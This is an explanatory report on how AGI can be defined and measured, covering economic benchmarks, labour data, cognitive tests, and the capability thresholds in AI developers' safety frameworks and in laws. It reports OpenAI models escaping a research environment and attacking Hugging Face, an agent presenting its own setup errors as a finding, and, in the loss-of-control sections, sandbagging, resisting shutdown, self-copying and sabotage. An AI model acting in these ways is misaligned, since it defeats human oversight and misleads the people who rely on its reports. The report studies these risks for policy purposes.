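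The computer scientist Julian Togelius argued in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024) that if a technology outperforms people at most valuable work, that work will become less valuable, and people will mostly stop doing it and find something else to do. A thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined that so few people would farm and that others would be rheumatologists or management consultants.

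More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and now very few do. As a worked example, suppose that the share fell from 55 percent to 1 percent, in round figures, that everyone earns the same wage, and that machines outperform people at all farm work and at nothing else.

| Weights | Farm work | Other work | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.55 × 1 | 0.45 × 0 | 0.55 |
| Current | 0.01 × 1 | 0.99 × 0 | 0.01 |

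The same farm machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work under the old weights, but at 1 percent of it under the current weights.

Neither result is satisfactory. Nobody thinks a combine harvester is AGI, or even a step toward it. But the 1 percent figure makes one of the largest changes in the history of work look trivial. Someone in 1800 who learned how small a share of today's economy farming is might conclude that farm machinery had little effect.

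With current weights, S can also fall when AI makes work cheaper. Imagine an economy that spends half its money on office work and half on manual work. If AI did all the office work at 2 percent of the old price, and people bought the same amounts of everything as before, office work's share of spending would fall from 50 percent to about 2 percent, and so would S. The cheaper the AI became, the further it would be from meeting the Charter's definition, even though it could still do all the office work.

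Togelius thinks it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would outperform people at work they invented in response to it. History supports his view, but his examples are machines that couldn't learn the new work. If AI learned new occupations as fast as people invented them, S would stay high even with current weights, and the measure would mostly reflect how quickly AI learns unfamiliar work.

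Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) contrasts the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of people's comparative advantage (the work at which they remain relatively most useful). *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* models a similar race, in which the amount of human work falls only if firms hand existing tasks to AI faster than new fields of work appear.

One remedy is to fix the weights in a particular year, as the forecasters do with their threshold of more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025. Statisticians similarly measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods each year. The basket eventually becomes outdated, and by 2045 the jobs of 2025 may no longer reflect the work people do. But the standard stays the same when machines improve. The high threshold also helps, since the farm machines, at 55 percent, would have fallen short of it.

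### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well AI does professional work without waiting for the effects to appear in economic statistics. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60 percent of the work was digital. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

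Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the finished product that a human expert made. The average task takes an expert seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet.

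Another expert in the same occupation grades the model by comparing its work with the human's, both unlabeled, and deciding which is better or whether they are equally good. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

When OpenAI introduced GDPval, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. Ties count in the model's favor, so with 14 percent ties, a model exactly as good as the human experts would win 43 percent of the time and score 57 percent, well below GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

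On these tasks, a model was already outperforming professionals most of the time. This doesn't establish that it met the Charter's definition, because GDPval covers only 44 of the 831 occupations for which OpenAI calculated total wages. Wages determined which occupations were included, but each has the same number of tasks regardless of its wages, so a score of 74 percent doesn't mean that AI can do 74 percent of $3 trillion worth of work.

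The grading is noisy as well. Human experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time, partly because they were judging style and layout as well as accuracy. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to hide which model had done the work, but they admit that experts may have recognized some of them. (OpenAI's models liked em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.)

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores on other tests of professional work instead of GDPval. On AutomationBench, for example, Astra scored 41.4 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra on GDPval's tasks and found it more efficient than Claude Fable 5.1, needing 24 turns per task instead of 60. As Brand and Burnham explain, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval compares models with one another and not with humans, so it can't show whether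 Astra beats professionals.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that benchmarks shouldn't choose subjects by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their test leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, biology and recursive self-improvement, where they expect the strongest models to matter most. This is a sensible way to track those models, but it can't show whether AI does most of the economy's valuable work, because it leaves out much of that work.

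### The Remote Labor Index

Experts wrote GDPval's tasks for the test, basing them on professional work. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. Its 240 projects include architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and product design. One requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another requires an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

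According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that pass.

The best published scores have risen quickly:

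| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figure, which comes from Anthropic's comparison of models. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra, the model with which OpenAI's president announced the AGI era, scored 20.8 percent, failing about four in five of these projects.

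Better testing explains some of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized their work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. But the testers had already lengthened the time limit and added software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent, so the models themselves must have improved a good deal.

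The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale Labs, also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then used it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for human evaluators, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 percent for human evaluators.

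For example, a client renovating a bathroom wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of the new design. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. To notice the defects, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which is the kind of work AI agents are still bad at.

The index's results also cast doubt on a popular way of summarizing AI's abilities, by the length of task that a model can complete. On RLI, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They still could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. A limit such as "12 hours of work" may be a useful measure of a model's ability in software but not in freelance work in general.

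As with GDPval, the main score doesn't weight projects by value, so a $200 logo counts as much as a project worth thousands. Scale Labs also calculates the dollars a model would have earned at the freelancers' prices, which is closer to S, but those prices would fall if AI could do the work for much less.

### Success at tasks and failure at jobs

A model can outperform professionals on most tasks in a test and still be unable to do any of their jobs. One reason is that someone has already done part of the job by writing the task. GDPval's requests contain all the context a model needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance dropped when they removed some of it. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, which files are current and whom to ask. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on a lot of unwritten knowledge,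 and RLI leaves out projects that require direct contact with a client.

Jobs also require reliability over many tasks. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks a week and AI does each one acceptably 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it will finish a week without a mistake only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Someone has to find the mistakes, and if checking a task takes nearly as long as doing it, the employer saves little.

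Epoch AI tested AI models on its own employees' work, including designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would apply to a human employee. Epoch would still have rejected every output or sent it back for revision.

In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their text limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An AI model could do most steps of such an experiment correctly and still reach a worthless conclusion.

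However, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch partly automated that step in its daily work and removed it from the test. The average score now leaves out something AI can do, which is the same weighting problem within a single office. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met Epoch's standard for employees.

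AI models seem to handle messy working conditions better than they did. APEX-Agents, a benchmark for work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, requires models to find the relevant documents among irrelevant ones. Brand and Burnham put the top score in February at 30 percent. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent, though on a revised set of tasks, so the two figures may not be comparable.

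Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would change jobs more than eliminate them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking. That seems right as long as checking needs a person. The argument would be much weaker if AI could reliably judge its own work, but the bathroom example suggests that it couldn't in July.

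In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI without reference to jobs, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He points out that in most jobs, using a computer is just one task among many. By his definition, Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, though it still falls well behind people in some areas.

If AI improves gradually, there may be no particular day when it starts to outperform people at most work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 job tasks. It found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. However, the tasks were all text-based, and the jump from 15.8 to 41.3 percent on RLI in about four months shows that progress on other kinds of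 work can be abrupt.

### Employment and output

Benchmarks measure whether AI can do a task. To study adoption, researchers have to look at what people use AI for and what happens to their jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53 percent of the population within three years of its mass-market introduction, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet. But that figure presumably includes people who ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month, so it doesn't show how much work AI does.

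Anthropic's Economic Index is more informative because it can show what people use Claude for, such as whether they use it more for programming or for legal work. A 2025 report from the index describes how unevenly places and businesses have adopted AI. But the index covers only one company's customers, and usage records can't show whether AI did a task better than the person would have, or whether anyone lost work as a result. A lawyer who uses Claude to check contracts, for example, may check more of them without anyone losing work.

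The best-known evidence of lost work concerns young people. Karger and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work after generative AI became widespread. Older workers saw little effect. This pattern would fit a situation in which AI could do a junior employee's tasks but a senior employee still had to check the work. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which also suggests that firms were relying on fewer, more experienced people.

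A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard complicates this explanation. They found a similar decline in early-career employment, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young workers, firms that adopted it should have cut junior jobs more than firms that didn't. Something else, such as weaker demand in the same industries, may have reduced hiring.

The Danish result is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that a firm needs fewer junior workers after it adopts AI. It is weaker evidence against an effect on the whole market. A firm that hasn't adopted AI might stop hiring because it expects to adopt it soon, or because a competitor that uses AI has taken its customers. Comparing firms would miss both effects. Other studies that Karger and colleagues cite point to small effects so far. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations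 had stayed broadly stable. Davis found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but that wages in those sectors had not fallen.

Output data have a different problem, because building AI adds to GDP before AI does any work. A new American data center counts toward US GDP as investment, minus the cost of any imported equipment, even if it then stands idle. Karger and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that AI's effect on the overall economy was still hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

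GDP can also miss some of what AI does, because it counts only what people pay. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI gives American consumers $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what they pay for it. If a free chatbot replaces a $200 consultation, measured output may fall by $200 even though the customer got the same advice. A low price reduces both a task's weight in S and its contribution to GDP.

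### Cognitive tests

The cognitive definition from Hendrycks and colleagues avoids this difficulty because its weights have nothing to do with prices. It divides the total of 100 percent equally among ten abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
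- speed

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper, scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from experience as a person does. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, which penalizes uneven abilities, lowers GPT-5's score to about 24 percent. Both models are old, so these scores are a poor guide to Astra or Fable 5.2.

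Equal weights are arbitrary too, since nobody has shown that hearing is exactly as important to general intelligence as reasoning. But the weights stay the same when a machine improves, so mathematics would still count for 10 percent even if AI left mathematicians without work.

A missing ability in this profile can also explain some of the failures at work. An employee who forgot every conversation overnight would have trouble keeping a job, even if they were good at mathematics. The cognitive score is therefore somewhat relevant to employment, but a low score isn't enough to determine which jobs a model could do, since many tasks don't require remembering earlier conversations.

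François Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his puzzle benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

The first two versions of his ARC-AGI test consist of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. Astra scored 98.5 percent on the first and 95 percent on the second, according to OpenAI. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, a player has to discover both the rules and the goal of each game. Every leading model scored below 1 percent when the foundation introduced it (Buntz, 2026). Later the same year, Astra achieved a near-perfect score with OpenAI's adapter.

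ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency by counting actions. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model had identified how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even when machines could solve the games.

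Astra therefore meets the efficiency standard on these games. ARC Prize doesn't consider this enough for AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

Each new version of ARC-AGI contains puzzles that current models can't solve, so the test changes as models improve, much as human work does in Togelius's argument. The difference is that ordinary people must be able to solve the puzzles without special training. If designers ran out of puzzles that people could solve and machines couldn't, they would have good evidence that the gap had closed. The economy has no similar stopping point, since people can earn a living from work that only a few of them can do or that customers prefer a human to do.

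### A research system that few people use

Suppose a company builds a system that does scientific research better than the best human teams, but only a few hundred of its own employees use it. Benchmarks and labor statistics would give very different impressions of this system, even if the company let outsiders test it.

| Measure | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Share of work, weighted by 2025 wages | Low if research is all it does well, because researchers earn a small part of all wages |
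| GDPval | Possibly high, because many of the tasks involve office research and writing |
| Remote Labor Index | Possibly low, because many projects require images, video or 3D models |
| Employment data | Almost no change, however capable the system is |
| GDP | Mainly the cost of building and running it, until its discoveries reach the market |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | High marks for reasoning and mathematics, but a total below 100 percent if it lacks any other ability |
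| ARC-AGI-3 | Probably high, but so is Astra's |

The test from Kan and colleagues would be more likely to distinguish the system from others, because the test includes biology, materials science and recursive self-improvement. Even a perfect score would not make the system AGI under a definition that requires it to do most economically valuable work.

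## Capability thresholds in safety frameworks and laws

A research system that only a few hundred people use could be dangerous long before it affected employment or met a broad definition of AGI. Companies preparing for such dangers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of specific dangerous abilities at which they promise to take precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve AI developers and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. (Magic, a coding company, is the only one of the twelve with AGI in its policy's title.)

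OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't use AGI as a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes the term in the company's mission statement, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) don't use it. All three companies consider whether AI could replace workers, but only a few kinds, mainly AI researchers.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

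OpenAI sets two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives "novice" actors (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the equipment, it can engineer or synthesize a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

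Anthropic also separates known weapons from new ones. A model reaches the first threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. The second threshold tests for labor substitution in a single, very unusual job. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that new weapons require, so that a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could do the work.

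Google DeepMind's wording is vaguer and also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the company's "critical capability level" if its help to people with low to medium resources would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". The company gives no figure for that scale.

The companies differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI's High level covers models that automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or that automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional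 severe harm. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

Even OpenAI's detailed wording leaves room for dispute. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. One escape is far from exploiting "many" critical systems, but it might count as a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

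### AI research

Of the thresholds in the three frameworks, those for AI research come closest to a definition of AGI. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level is recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. One indicator of this level is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is achieving an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months.

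The second indicator is easier to check but comes late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it could confirm that the model was Critical. The first indicator could give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains what would make a research scientist superhuman. It adds that outside organizations helped evaluate GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none did so for self-improvement.

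Anthropic also has two tests. A model passes the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. LEAP's definition of AGI has the same cost limit but covers every desk job. The second test is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research.

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally increase computing threefold and efficiency threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply from year to year, doubling would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

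In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the second test. If AI doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would look normal, and Anthropic would not consider the test passed, because the trend might continue. Anthropic acknowledged that the start of dramatic self-improvement "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google DeepMind sets separate levels for accelerating AI development and automating it. A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has made progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a roughly comparable cost. Only the acceleration level requires that the model actually be used, so an automated researcher that a company kept switched off could still reach the automation level.

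### Loss of control

OpenAI studies several abilities related to a model escaping human control, but has no High or Critical level for such an escape. They include acting for a long time without direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", which means performing differently on safety tests than in real use. Some of these abilities lead to extra requirements, mainly when the model is already High or Critical in another category.

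Google DeepMind has a lower kind of threshold for this danger, called a "tracked capability level". A model reaches it when it is good enough at understanding its own situation and getting around basic oversight that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Anthropic's threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. Such a system must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it might influence how its successors are trained, but not in a shop. A definition of AGI based on ability alone would not distinguish between these two uses.

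### What the companies promise to do

| Company | Threshold | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biological or cyber | Secure the model, and add safeguards against misuse before release. For cyber, also add safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI | High, self-improvement | Secure the model |
| OpenAI | Critical, any category | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security |
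| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve existing filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk |
| Anthropic | Automated research | Log and analyze all critical AI development, test alignment, pursue ambitious security projects and get an outside review |
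| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for misuse | Make a written case for safety before external release, and protect the model from theft |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels for AI research | Do the same before high-risk internal use too, with stronger security |
| Google DeepMind | Loss of control | Assess the risk periodically, and add safeguards if it is unacceptable |

Of the three frameworks, only OpenAI's directly requires the company to halt development when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI soon had to interpret that requirement for Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It designated Astra Critical in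 *Path to Astra* on September 1 and launched it two days later.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI attributed these delays to both the attack on Hugging Face and Astra.

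The threshold had real effects, but the requirement to "halt further development" did not prevent OpenAI from launching the model less than a month later. The launch may be consistent with the framework, which lets work resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI decides what that standard is, and had not defined it when it wrote the framework.

### Changes since 2025

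When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the list of dangers it only studies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading or excluding key risks. OpenAI said persuasion called for solutions across society and didn't fit its criteria for severe harm.

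Google DeepMind tightened its critical levels in September 2025 to focus on the worst threats (Google DeepMind, 2025), then added tracked levels for less extreme harm in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement, but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

Anthropic made the largest change. In 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were ready. On February 24, 2026, it replaced these promises with a plan for itself and more ambitious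 recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic said that the overall risk depends on every developer. It said that if the careful developers paused and the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay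 until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remains free to pause in other situations.

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous situation. Its argument is strongest if the competitor would continue at the same speed whatever Anthropic did. If competitors are racing partly because Anthropic is, a pause might slow them too, and the old commitment would have been worth more than the company now suggests.

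The other two companies also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI announces the change. Google DeepMind recommends very strong security for a model that can automate AI research, but adds the condition that this security "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole."

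### Thresholds in law

According to GovAI, companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these kinds of behavior:

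- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law defines what counts as a catastrophe, but each company chooses the level of capability at which to act.

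California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's own, which starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, giving existential threats as an example, and addresses SB 53 in a separate document.

The EU AI Act uses a more general trigger, imposing extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", chiefly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, even if nobody has found a dangerous ability in it.

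A code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the Act. It names four risks that they should always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They also have to look for other risks. The EU thus uses a general measure to choose which models to check, and mostly a list of dangers to decide what to check them for.

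This has made OpenAI's list of risks longer. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with the California law and the EU code. It has risk tiers for the same four dangers as the code. These include harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped a year earlier, and loss of control, for which OpenAI's main framework has no threshold.

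Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act uses AGI or superintelligence as a trigger. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a definition of artificial superintelligence in their September 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The definition covers systems that can work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and might be able to modify themselves in ways that escape human control.

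That wording combines a cognitive definition with self-improvement and doesn't mention jobs. Its second condition is roughly what others call AGI, so "superintelligence" here could begin at the human level. A system must meet all three conditions, so one that could design a new pathogen but do little else would not qualify.

### Why specific abilities

That pathogen designer illustrates why companies and legislators prefer lists of capabilities. A single ability can cause a catastrophe, while most definitions of AGI require many. A company that waited for a general system before protecting against biological weapons might be years too late.

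The method for choosing thresholds also favors specific abilities. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities each would require. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below these critical levels, in case a model reaches one before its next assessment. Using this method for AGI would require first deciding what harm AGI might cause.

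Different dangers also require different precautions. Filters on a chatbot's answers can make it harder for a customer to get help with a weapon, but they do not stop an employee from stealing the model or an AI agent from sabotaging research inside the company. A safety team that learned a model was AGI would still not know which of these problems to work on.

OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. There must be an identifiable way for the ability to cause harm, a test that closely tracks it, and a plausible scenario in which the harm is severe. The harm must also be impossible with the tools available before advanced AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the list of tracked abilities short enough for the company to test every important model for all of them.

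### What a list can miss

The same criteria exclude any danger that nobody has foreseen or learned to measure, however serious. They also exclude many slow-moving dangers. If AI gradually put millions of people out of work, the damage could exceed hundreds of billions of dollars, but governments could respond along the way with retraining or income support. OpenAI would probably not count job loss, one of the public's main fears about AI, as severe harm.

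Suppose a company builds an AI system that can plan, negotiate and supervise staff well enough to manage large organizations better than any executive, and banks and government departments come to depend on it. The system has little knowledge of biology, is mediocre at hacking and has never been used to develop AI. It might be close to AGI under OpenAI's Charter, and a serious mistake or a bad goal could do enormous damage, but it would not reach any of the High or Critical levels in OpenAI's framework.

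Other thresholds might apply to the system. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings could apply because so many institutions rely on the system, and Google DeepMind's threshold for loss of control could apply if the system could evade oversight. The EU AI Act would cover the system if its training used enough computing power.

A real system this capable would also be unlikely to have such gaps, since the planning and reasoning that make a good manager are useful in a laboratory too. The threshold for AI research is a partial substitute for a general one. Anthropic included it partly because automated AI research could make all the other listed dangers develop very quickly. These are good reasons to expect a list to cover most broadly capable systems, but they depend on the abilities developing together.

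Companies can also add dangers to their frameworks as they learn about them, though sometimes only after something has gone wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had not been monitoring all the training and internal use in which models had access to tools.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed more general limits. *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Pachocki urged rival companies to adopt perplexity as a common measure of capability and to agree on shared safety limits. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity usually indicates a more capable model.

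A limit on perplexity doesn't require anyone to foresee a particular danger. But later training can make a model much better at using tools or planning while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text, so this limit alone could miss important improvements. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text and adjust for the different ways models divide it into pieces.

Altman and Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. Such a limit would be as hard to test as OpenAI's 2023 definition of AGI, "generally smarter than humans", for the same reasons.

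## Which definitions give warning of catastrophic risk

Companies track dangers one at a time, but a definition of AGI could still serve as a general warning. For this to work, AI would have to meet the definition early enough for someone to act before it could cause a catastrophe. But a definition that AI meets far too early doesn't help. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, AGI arrived with the first large language models, well before any catastrophe. A government that accepts this standard still doesn't know whether it has two years to prepare or twenty.

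### Five definitions and five dangers

The answer depends on the exact wording, so suppose the main kinds of definition set these standards:

- **Labor substitution:** AI can do most paid work.
- **Profit:** AI has earned its developer $100 billion, roughly as in the Microsoft contract.
- **Cognitive breadth:** AI gets full marks on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test.
- **Research automation:** AI can do all the work of AI researchers without human help.
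- **Every task:** machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is AI Impacts' standard for HLMI.

AI could lead to catastrophe in several ways. Someone could use it to make a weapon that kills thousands of people, or to shut down hospitals and power grids. AI could act against its developers' wishes in ways they can't stop, or improve itself faster than anyone can check the results. Even if no single disaster occurs, people could hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose their influence over the economy and the government.

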